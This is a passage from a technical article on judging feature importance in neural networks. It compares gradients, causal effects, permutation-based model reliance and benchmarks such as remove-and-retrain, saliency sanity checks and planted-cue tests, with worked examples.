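Where no physical adjoint exists, Chen and colleagues suggest three checks, which they applied to a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The sensitivities were similar across 11 past events, even when the strongest events were removed in turn. These sensitivities also correctly predicted how the network responded to larger changes, and they matched known precursors, such as early warming in the eastern Pacific and weaker trade winds. A network that was consistently wrong about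 the ocean would also pass the first two checks. Only the third compares the network with outside evidence, and it works best for relationships scientists already understand.

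## Correlated features and causal effects

Ranking features by a network's derivatives can mislead even when the derivatives are exact. A partial derivative holds every other feature fixed, but features in real data tend to change together. A sensitivity therefore measures only the network's direct response to a feature, which can differ from the feature's statistical association with the target and from the effect on the target of changing the feature in the world.

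### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose the target is a signal that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a network sees two features:

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The noise is standard normal and independent of the signal. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves only the signal. Its sensitivities are 1 and −1, so ranking the features by absolute sensitivity gives a tie.

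Yet x₂ is unrelated to the target. Guessing the signal from x₂ alone would be right half the time, compared with 84% of the time using the sign of x₁ and always using both features. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. Its slope is negative because, among cases with the same x₁, a higher x₂ means a lower signal.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) covers a more general case in which x₂ is only correlated with the noise in x₁. If the noise has standard deviation s₁, x₂ has standard deviation s₂ and their correlation is c, the best linear classifier gives x₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on x₁. With c = 0.9, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large in magnitude as that of the only informative feature.

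Scaling by standard deviations helps a little. In that case x₁ has a standard deviation of 3.16, because it contains both the signal and the noise, so the scaled scores are 3.16 for x₁ and 2.7 for the suppressor. In this two-feature problem, the informative feature always ranks first after scaling, but the suppressor's score can be very close.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model would use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. In photographs, the lighting or the weather could play the same role.

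### Two readings of the same slope

Haufe and colleagues consider it misleading to call x₂ important. They argue that people who use explanations to check models, make discoveries or choose treatments assume that an important feature has some statistical association with the target. A feature can score highly on the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME or SHAP without any such association. A doctor who saw age highlighted might reject a sound model or look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many popular methods on artificial data containing suppressors and found that they performed poorly by this standard.

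The opposing view is that a feature matters to a network if the output depends on it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with an example in which f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁. Versions of SHAP that fill in missing features using their correlations with the known ones give x₂ half of the credit even though f does not depend on it, which Janzing and colleagues regard as a mistake. By the same standard, x₂ belongs in the ranking for x₁ − x₂, because changing it changes the output. Shuffling x₂ also raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2.

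Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for instance to prune the rest. But they question what "using" a feature means. The output of the model x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, so it is statistically independent of x₂ even though the model subtracts x₂.

Both sides are right about the example, and which one to follow depends on what the ranking is for. The sensitivity of −1 correctly describes the function, and a developer who deleted x₂ because it was unrelated to the target would lose 16 percentage points of accuracy, even after retraining. But it would be wrong to infer from the slope that x₂ by itself carries information about the target.

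### Looking for the signal instead of the filter

Finding where the signal appears in the data requires a different calculation. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) distinguish a linear model's filter from its pattern. The filter is the list of weights that extracts the signal, here (1, −1). The pattern shows how the features change with the signal, and is (1, 0) here because the signal affects x₁ but not x₂.

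The filter depends heavily on the noise. If x₂ recorded the noise at twice its strength, the best filter would become (1, −0.5), but the pattern would stay the same. The weights alone therefore cannot reveal the pattern, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate it from data:

pattern = cov(x, y) / var(y)

Here y is the model's output, and the covariance measures how much each feature varies with it. In the example, y is the signal and has a variance of 1. Its covariance with x₁ is 1 and with x₂ is 0, which gives the correct pattern.

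In a deep network, they estimate patterns for each unit. A ReLU unit has to filter out noise only when it is active, so they fit one pattern for inputs that activate the unit and another for those that do not. Their method PatternNet then runs a backward pass with patterns in place of weights, while its companion, PatternAttribution, uses the product of each weight and its pattern entry.

They tested the patterns on VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and checked how much of the unit's output a linear formula could still recover from the remainder. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal's direction was little better than using a random direction. The learned patterns left much less information about the output in the remainder.

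In a second test, they replaced small patches of each image with the patch's average colour, starting with the highest-ranked patches. The classifier's confidence fell fastest when the ranking used two patterns per unit. The version with one pattern per unit solves the linear example perfectly, but in this test it did worse than the version based on weights and beat only a random order. Solving the linear example is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a deep network.

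Haufe and colleagues cite two newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which extend the idea to other nonlinear models and to individual predictions. They report better results on nonlinear benchmarks. These methods exclude suppressors only under certain conditions, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score is unclear when a suppressor also contains a little of the signal.

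### A feature that acts through another

A feature can also have no gradient and a large effect. Suppose that x₁ influences x₂, and the network uses only x₂:

x₂ = 2x₁ + noise
f = 3x₂

The sensitivity to x₁ is 0. But if someone raises x₁ by one unit in the world, x₂ rises by 2 and the prediction rises by 6. A feature like x₂, which passes on another feature's influence, is called a mediator.

The direct effect of x₁ is the change in the prediction when x₂ stays fixed. The total effect also includes the change that passes through x₂:

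total effect = ∂f/∂x₁ + ∂f/∂x₂ × (change in x₂ per unit of x₁) = 0 + 3 × 2 = 6

The suppressor example is the reverse case if x₂ causes the noise in x₁, as age does in blood pressure. Raising x₂ by one unit then raises x₁ by one unit, and the two changes cancel in x₁ − x₂. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines average direct, indirect and total effects on a network's output. For a rise of one unit, these effects in the linear examples are as follows:

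| Feature | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ in the suppressor example | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ in the mediator example | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂ in the mediator example | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the mediator example, x₂ ranks first by gradient and x₁ ranks first by total effect. Pattern-based methods do not resolve this disagreement. If the whole model is a single linear unit, PatternNet gives x₁ a positive score because x₁ rises and falls with the output, while PatternAttribution gives x₁ a score of zero because the weight on x₁ is zero.

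The gradient cannot give the total effect, because nothing in the network shows that x₁ influences x₂. Fitting a line to the data would give the right slope of 2 here. But if a third variable drove both features, the slope could be the same even though changing x₁ would not change x₂. The analyst needs to know or assume how the features influence one another.

Partial dependence plots have the same limitation. They show the average prediction when one feature is set to a chosen value and the others keep their recorded values. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that these plots show direct effects. For total effects, it proposes a separate plot that requires a causal model of the features.

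Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) examined house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices tended to be higher further from the main employment centres. But in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, greater distance lowered the predicted price when everything else stayed fixed. Zhao and Hastie explain that inner districts may have drawbacks such as more crime, while people will pay to live closer to work if two areas are otherwise alike. This direct effect was substantial only very close to the centres.

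### When a slope is a causal effect

A gradient always has one causal interpretation, because the values entered into a network cause its output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Janzing and colleagues make this explicit by distinguishing an object's true features from the values entered into the model. An analyst can change one entered value and leave the rest alone, even if the true features could never vary separately. The sensitivity is the effect of a very small change of this kind.

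As in the earlier example of credit limits, a feature can affect the prediction without affecting the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie describe a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. Adding a few points to a student's grade would raise the estimate, but the student would not have studied any longer. Zhao and Hastie also discuss a model built by Caruana and colleagues (2015) that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital relied on the model and treated asthma patients as low-risk, some of them could die as a result.

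Zhao and Hastie set out when a fitted model can show effects on the real outcome. The model must predict well, and the analyst must know enough about the causes at work to choose which features to hold fixed. Those features must satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- None of the features held fixed is itself an effect of the feature under study.
- Together, they block every path through which a common cause could link the feature under study to the outcome.

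If the criterion holds and f gives the true average outcome for every combination of features, then the average outcome after setting x₁ to a is

E[Y | do(x₁ = a)] = E[f(a, other features)]

where "do" marks an intervention and the average on the right runs over the other features as they occur in the whole population. Zhao and Hastie point out that the right-hand side is also the formula for partial dependence. For a smooth f, differentiating both sides shows that the average sensitivity to x₁, with x₁ set to a, is the slope of the causal effect.

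This result applies to the signed mean, not the root-mean-square sensitivity, because positive and negative effects on different people should cancel in an average causal effect.

The criterion can hold for one feature and fail for another in the same model. In the mediator example, suppose x₂ causes an outcome equal to 3x₂. The slope of 3 for x₂ is its full effect on the outcome, because holding x₁ fixed blocks none of that effect. But the slope of 0 for x₁ is only its direct effect, because it leaves out the effect x₁ has through x₂. Ranking the features by slope therefore compares a full effect with a direct one, even though the model is perfect.

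A model can also predict well and still have the wrong slopes, as the previous section showed. Zhao and Hastie fitted three kinds of model to data on 398 car models to estimate how acceleration affects fuel economy with the other features held fixed. The estimated effect was small in all three, but its trend differed. Zhao and Hastie recommend treating plots of such estimates as a source of hypotheses, not as a replacement for an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

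### Average causal effects from derivatives

*Neural Network Attributions*, by Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), estimates the average effect on the output of setting a feature to any chosen value. For a feature xᵢ set to α, the average causal effect is

ACE(α) = E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term over all values in the feature's range, with each value equally likely.

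For the earlier function g = x₁² + x₂, suppose x₁ ranges from −3 to 3 and x₂ has a mean of zero. The average output after setting x₁ to α is α², and the baseline is 3, so the effect is α² − 3. This is −3 at x₁ = 0, where the gradient with respect to x₁ is zero, and 6 at x₁ = 3.

Running the network on the whole dataset for every value of α would take a lot of computation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use derivatives to avoid this. They evaluate the network at the mean input μ, with feature i replaced by α, and add a correction for the spread of the other features:

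E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ × (sum over all pairs j, k of the second derivative of f with respect to xⱼ and xₖ, times their covariance)

The first-derivative terms are zero because the features' deviations from their means average to zero. The covariances involving the feature being set are also zero because that feature no longer varies. The approximation assumes a smooth network. In a network built only from ReLU units, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction is also zero.

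They tested the method on a network that classified sequences of numbers with 98.9% accuracy. The correct class depended only on the first three numbers. The third number had no average causal effect, but Integrated Gradients attributed some importance to it. To check, they replaced each of the three numbers with random noise in a million sequences. Replacing the third changed no predictions, so the network was indeed not using it. But replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed only 9, although the second had a larger average causal effect than the first.

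The method assumes that features do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden cause. In the mediator example, it would change x₁ while holding x₂ at its usual average, giving an effect of 0 instead of 6. In a feedforward network, it therefore measures an average direct effect on the prediction. For recurrent networks that feed their outputs back in as later inputs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues recompute the later inputs after each change, which captures some indirect effects.

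### Kinds of relevance

*Null importance*, by Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), classifies importance measures by what it means for a feature not to matter. A feature has no functional relevance if changing it while the other features stay fixed never changes the model's output. It has no marginal relevance if it is statistically independent of the target, and no conditional relevance if it adds no information about the target once all the other features are known. It has no causal relevance if intervening on it does not change the target's distribution.

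A sensitivity of zero shows only that, to a first approximation, a feature has no functional relevance at one input. The table applies the broader definitions to the two examples. It assumes that x₂ is the source of the noise in the first example and that x₂ causes the target, which equals 3x₂, in the second.

| Kind of relevance | x₂ in the suppressor example | x₁ in the mediator example |
|---|---|---|
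| Functional | Yes | No |
| Marginal | No | Yes |
| Conditional | Yes | No |
| Causal | No | Yes |

Functional and conditional relevance agree in both columns. Raskutti and colleagues prove that this must happen, for a sufficiently regular function, when the model gives the target exactly and no feature is fully determined by the others. With duplicated features, a network can respond to a feature that adds no information. Marginal and causal relevance agree here because each feature varies independently of everything except its own effects, as it would in a randomised experiment. They differ in the teacher's case because grades are associated with study time but do not cause it.

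The differences matter when someone checks a model for discrimination. Suppose a hiring test adds 5 points to the scores of one group, although ability does not differ between groups. A network that predicts ability by subtracting those 5 points is highly sensitive to group membership, but its predictions are independent of group. It satisfies demographic parity, which Raskutti and colleagues describe as an absence of marginal relevance, but fails their version of individual fairness, which requires the sensitivity to be zero. A network that reported the test score unchanged would pass this gradient test but favour one group by 5 points. Haufe and colleagues likewise warn that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute in order to remove its influence.

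Raskutti and colleagues also compared twelve methods on real data from 461 breast tumours, of which 362 were ductal and 99 lobular. They trained a random forest to distinguish the two types using 300 measurements of gene activity and proteins. Its predictions on held-out tumours were moderately good, with an area under the curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probability changed abruptly with its level. Knockoffs, which test for conditional relevance by comparing each feature with an artificial copy, gave no evidence that beta-catenin added anything to the other measurements. The forest's average prediction hardly changed with the level of the microRNA MIMAT0000267, yet this microRNA scored highly under both knockoffs and the lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero. The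 protein E-cadherin got modest scores from both kinds of method.

A biologist choosing molecules for an experiment would therefore get different candidates from different methods. Raskutti and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of relevance that the methods target, but the models also differed. Knockoffs and the lasso used the data directly, while Integrated Gradients was applied to the forest, so some of the disagreement could come from what the forest had failed to learn. The forest's output also changes in steps, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the scores for beta-catenin depend on a discrete approximation that a neural network would not need. About 80% of the variation between methods was in how widely they spread their scores across features. The contrast between functional and conditional relevance appeared in a further 14%.

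## Do gradient rankings match what the network relies on?

Many people rank features by gradient to learn which ones the network needs for accurate predictions. This is called model reliance, and an analyst can measure it directly for one feature at a time. To test whether gradients reveal it, researchers have also built networks whose reliance they knew in advance.

### Defining model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance by comparing two averages of the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. The original loss is the network's expected loss on ordinary cases. For the switched loss, each case keeps its true outcome y and its other features, but takes its value of x₁ from a different case drawn at random. The feature then has its usual distribution but carries no information about the outcome. Writing x₁′ for the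 borrowed value and x₂ for all the other features,

e_orig = E[L(f(x₁, x₂), y)]
e_switch = E[L(f(x₁′, x₂), y)]
model reliance = e_switch / e_orig, or alternatively e_switch − e_orig

If we add noise with variance 1 to the target of f = 3x₁ + x₂, the function from the first section, the original squared-error loss is 1. Switching x₁ raises the loss to 19 and switching x₂ raises it to 3, so the ratios to the original loss are 19 and 3, while the differences stay at 18 and 2.

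For a single network, the ratio and the difference always rank the features in the same order, but they can disagree in comparisons between networks or datasets. If the noise had a variance of 100, the differences would still be 18 and 2, but the ratios would fall to 1.18 and 1.02. The ratio is also undefined for a network that predicts perfectly, because its original loss is zero.

A ratio of 1 means that switching the feature does not change the average loss. The ratio can also be lower than 1. For example, if a network predicts −x₁ when the target is x₁, its loss is 4, and switching x₁ reduces it to 2, giving a ratio of 0.5.

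To estimate the switched loss, Fisher and colleagues combine each case's value of x₁ with the outcome and remaining features of every other case. With 1,000 cases, that takes 999,000 runs of the network. They also give a version that needs fewer runs, which splits the cases into two halves and swaps the values of x₁ between them. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, also needs fewer runs than using all the pairs, because it shuffles the column once and records the rise in error.

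These scores describe one network, and another equally accurate network may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define model class reliance, the range of scores among all models of a given type whose loss is close to that of a reference model. If even the highest score in this range is low, an analyst can drop the feature without losing much accuracy, whichever of those models they use. If the lowest score is high, all of those models rely heavily on the feature. Fisher and colleagues show how to compute the range for linear models and some related ones, but leave neural networks as an open problem.

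### Error instead of output, and larger changes

Model reliance measures changes in the error, while sensitivity measures changes in the output. Suppose the target is x₁ but a network has learned f = x₁ + 0.5x₃, where x₃ is standard normal noise. The sensitivities to x₁ and x₃ are 1 and 0.5. Switching x₃ replaces one random number with another, so the loss stays at 0.25 and the network's reliance on x₃ is zero. x₃ moves the output, as the gradient indicates, but does not improve the predictions. The earlier network for Californian house prices had a similar problem with longitude and latitude.

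Whether a network relies on a feature also depends on the choice of loss. If a classifier's score is 10x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always 1 or −1 and x₂ lies between −3 and 3, then shuffling x₂ changes the predicted probabilities but never the predicted class. The network therefore relies on x₂ if the loss depends on the probabilities, but not if the loss only counts wrong answers.

Model reliance also uses changes as large as those in the data, so fine detail in the function distorts it less. Sensitivity ranked x₂ first in the earlier function x₁ + 0.1 sin(10πx₂). But if the network predicts its target perfectly, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 0.167, and shuffling x₂ by only 0.01.

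### Shuffling correlated features

Shuffling a column can create combinations of values that never occur in reality. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men, and it has not learned what to predict for them because the training data contains no such cases.

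They measured the resulting bias by training networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 cases, using a target that was linear in ten features. The first five features had a coefficient of 1. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the networks' scores put both above the three other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Random forests showed the same bias. Linear models did not, because they extend the same straight line to the unfamiliar combinations of feature values.

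Hooker and Mentch attribute the bias to extrapolation. Most of the shuffled points lie far from the training data, where a flexible model's output depends on chance details of training. Gradients can have the same weakness. In the earlier example where x₂ always equals x₁, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 100(x₂ − x₁) make identical predictions on real data. If x₁ has a variance of 1, shuffling it raises the mean squared error of the first function by 2 and that of the second by 19,602. So when features are strongly correlated, agreement between a gradient ranking and a permutation ranking is weak evidence that either is right.

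Exchanging a feature's values only between cases whose other features are similar avoids impossible inputs. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version of model reliance along these lines, which measures how much a network relies on information in x₁ that the other features do not contain. For the duplicated columns, it gives zero to both features in both functions, even to x₁ in the function x₁, which uses no other column.

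In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose a form of conditional model reliance, a version of knockoffs, and restricted designs for plots of accumulated local effects, which add up the changes in prediction over small steps in a feature. They report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

Another remedy is to delete the feature, train a new network and compare the errors. This also avoids impossible inputs, but Fisher and colleagues point out that the result depends on two models and does not show how much either relies on the feature. If x₂ duplicates x₁, a network retrained without x₁ can use x₂ instead. Retraining therefore shows whether a feature is replaceable, which is usually what a company needs to know when deciding whether to keep buying data. An auditor who wants to know what the current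 network uses would need a different test.

### Early comparisons on small networks

Gevrey and colleagues compared methods on a single dataset, which related the density of brown trout nests to features of their habitat. They ranked partial derivatives first because the method gave the most complete results, and ranked a method that varied one feature at a time second. Adding noise to the features and dividing up the network's weights both ranked the features well, but were unstable. Adding or removing features one at a time and retraining did worst. Nobody knew the true importance of the habitat features, so the study could not show which ranking was correct.

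In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) repeated the comparison on simulated data, for which they knew the true ranking. A method based on connection weights reached an average similarity of 0.92 with that ranking. The other methods, including partial derivatives, scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's algorithm, then the most common method in ecology, did worst. Only the connection-weight method consistently ranked every feature correctly, while the others identified only the first few important features or none at all.

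This result is weaker evidence against gradients than it appears, because the two methods are closely related. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ holds the slopes of the hidden units at a particular input. The connection-weight method multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products, which gives W₂W₁, the gradient with every slope set to 1.

Leaving out the slopes can help when the output rises or falls steadily with each feature. A hidden unit that has levelled off at most of the recorded inputs contributes little to the gradient there, even if it accounts for much of the output's change across the feature's whole range. But leaving out the slopes fails when a feature's effect changes direction. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two paths have weights of 1 and −1, so the connection-weight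 score is 0, as if the network ignored x, whereas the root-mean-square sensitivity is 1.

So the 0.92 is good evidence for using connection weights when effects are close to linear, but it gives no reason to prefer them for a U-shaped effect, such as that of temperature on electricity demand. Olden and colleagues also compared the rankings with importance in the simulated data, which a network may have learned imperfectly.

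### Removing pixels and retraining

For images, researchers needed a way to test a ranking without already knowing the correct one. They can blank out the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls, but accuracy can fall just because the blanked images look so different from the training images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the network had not been trained on such images, rather than because information was missing.

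Their benchmark, remove and retrain, therefore ranks the pixels in every training and test image, replaces a chosen share of the highest-ranked ones, and trains five networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, removing these pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, so a lower number means a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
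|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Signed gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than removing pixels at random. The gradients in the table kept their signs, so the pixels with the most strongly negative slopes ranked last. People often cite this result as evidence against gradients, but when Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients first, which ranks pixels by the size of their gradients alone, removing the top-ranked pixels did slightly more damage than removing pixels at random.

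SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of an image, so it ranks pixels by their root-mean-square sensitivity over those copies. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, did very badly. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.0% after removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients over the copies, did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. Sarpong and Commey describe it as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable, so its success is a little odd if the gradient's value is supposed to be what matters.

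The shape of the removed region may be part of the explanation. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a new network can recover much of the information in scattered missing pixels from the ones around them. It cannot do this when a whole object is missing, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods appeared to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same kind of problem, a persistent bias towards blurry rankings, and therefore advises more caution in using the benchmark to choose between methods.

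A poor score therefore shows that other networks can work without the highest-ranked pixels, but it doesn't prove that the original network ignored them. If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels very probably held information that the original network could use, though a blurry ranking produces such a fall more easily than a sharp one.

### Images with an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) changed the benchmark in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* to compare each ranking with its reverse. They trained one network on images showing only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images showing only those with the smallest. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, which should be zero for a random ranking.

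For simple networks, the scores were positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothing. For larger networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. This test used the size of the gradient, so the gradient's sign cannot explain the poor scores. However, the test still compares retrained networks, and the pattern of the remaining pixels could affect the result.

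To remove that doubt, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

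When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients for one image also highlight places where the useful information appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They proved that this can happen in an idealised case where the signal appears in one of several possible positions and a network with one very wide hidden layer separates the classes by the largest possible margin. At least one such network has a loss gradient that is the same size at every position where the signal could appear and zero at all other positions.

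A much smaller example shows why. Suppose one of two features is 1 or −1, the other is 0, and the target is their sum. The function f = x₁ + x₂ predicts the target exactly. At the input (1, 0), both sensitivities are 1, although only x₁ carries information about this case. The slope for x₂ is still correct, because raising x₂ would raise the output. Gradient times input gives 1 and 0, the right attribution for this input.

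Over the whole dataset, the two features matter equally and have equal root-mean-square sensitivities. Feature leakage is therefore mainly a problem for explaining single predictions. It should do less harm to a ranking of the columns in a table, where each column has a fixed meaning. Varma's earlier experiment on handwritten digits also used a single ranking for all images, and the digits are in roughly the same place in each. The top-ranked pixels in that experiment were far more useful than the bottom-ranked ones.

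Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, largely removed the leakage. These networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern, and their scores on the real photographs were also positive. On the house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary networks. Shah and colleagues left open exactly how adversarial training does this. The method is useful to someone who can choose how to train a network, but the retrained network's gradients do not explain the original network.

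### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

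The plain gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. This method sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which gives crisp pictures. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

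For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the rankings kept the signs of the attributions. When they did, the correlation between the rankings before and after randomization dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Without signs, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph, because both methods multiply by the pixel values.

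A map that fails this test depends mostly on the image and so cannot show what the network has learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that a map does show this. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass, because different weights would give different numbers.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that even a failed sanity check can be misleading. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Correct maps for the two networks would then look similar because of the picture, whatever method produced them.

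Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps of trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In another, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. For the trained networks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and the maps of random networks looked different. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed the test, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

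On their photographs, the gradients of an ordinary network did well even though the relevant object could appear in either position, which is somewhat at odds with the BlockMNIST result. The evidence is mostly example pictures. The network had also learned from a large collection of photographs before it saw the pairs, so leakage may well depend on the task and the training.

### Planted cues

A more direct test is to make a network rely on something irrelevant and check whether its gradients reflect this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted photographs of birds onto skies and of dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the backgrounds.

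They compared each method's map with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using a similarity score on which identical maps score 1 and random maps almost 0. The plain gradient scored 0.62 and Integrated Gradients 0.70. The scores rose to 0.83 and 0.85 against a less strict ideal that accounted for how each method highlights a background with no animal. Both methods showed reasonably well what this network relied on.

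People found the maps harder to use. In a study with 54 participants, those who saw gradient maps gave a sound network a median rating of 4 out of 5, and gave a network trained on images with planted backgrounds a median of 2. Most said that the faulty network's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended that network.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then studied a harder problem, in which an engineer receives a network without knowing what cue to look for. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To find out whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class, and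 as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

These are the similarity scores for plain gradient maps with the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, and the tag itself | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the tag itself | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Reliant and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

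The maps for networks that relied on the tag highlighted it, but the maps for normal networks highlighted it nearly as much, and slightly more on dog breeds. A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues use the bottom row to argue that the maps would not alert an engineer who saw only untagged images. This part of the evidence is less convincing, because scores between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps of the two networks did differ. But an engineer normally has no sound copy of the network to compare it with, and two sound networks might differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

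They also ran a study with 200 participants, which tested SmoothGrad instead of the plain gradient. The median rating for a faulty network was 3 out of 5, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty network had been warned and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

For a suspected cue, the researchers' own test of reliance is better than any of the maps. They added the tag to some images and counted how many predictions changed, which measures the effect directly and takes a few runs of the network. A gradient map is more useful for suggesting which cues to add.

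### Recent tests with known answers

When researchers plant a cue in the data, they still can't be completely sure how the trained network uses it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial datasets with models whose internal mechanism is known. Like a unit test in software, each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction between features, two effects that cancel, or a jump in the output.

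Some results of such tests follow from the definition of a derivative. The plain gradient must succeed on a linear model whose features share a common scale and fail on a function that is flat except for a jump. An overall score therefore depends on how many tests of each kind the benchmark contains, so separate scores for each kind are more useful to someone who knows roughly how their network behaves.

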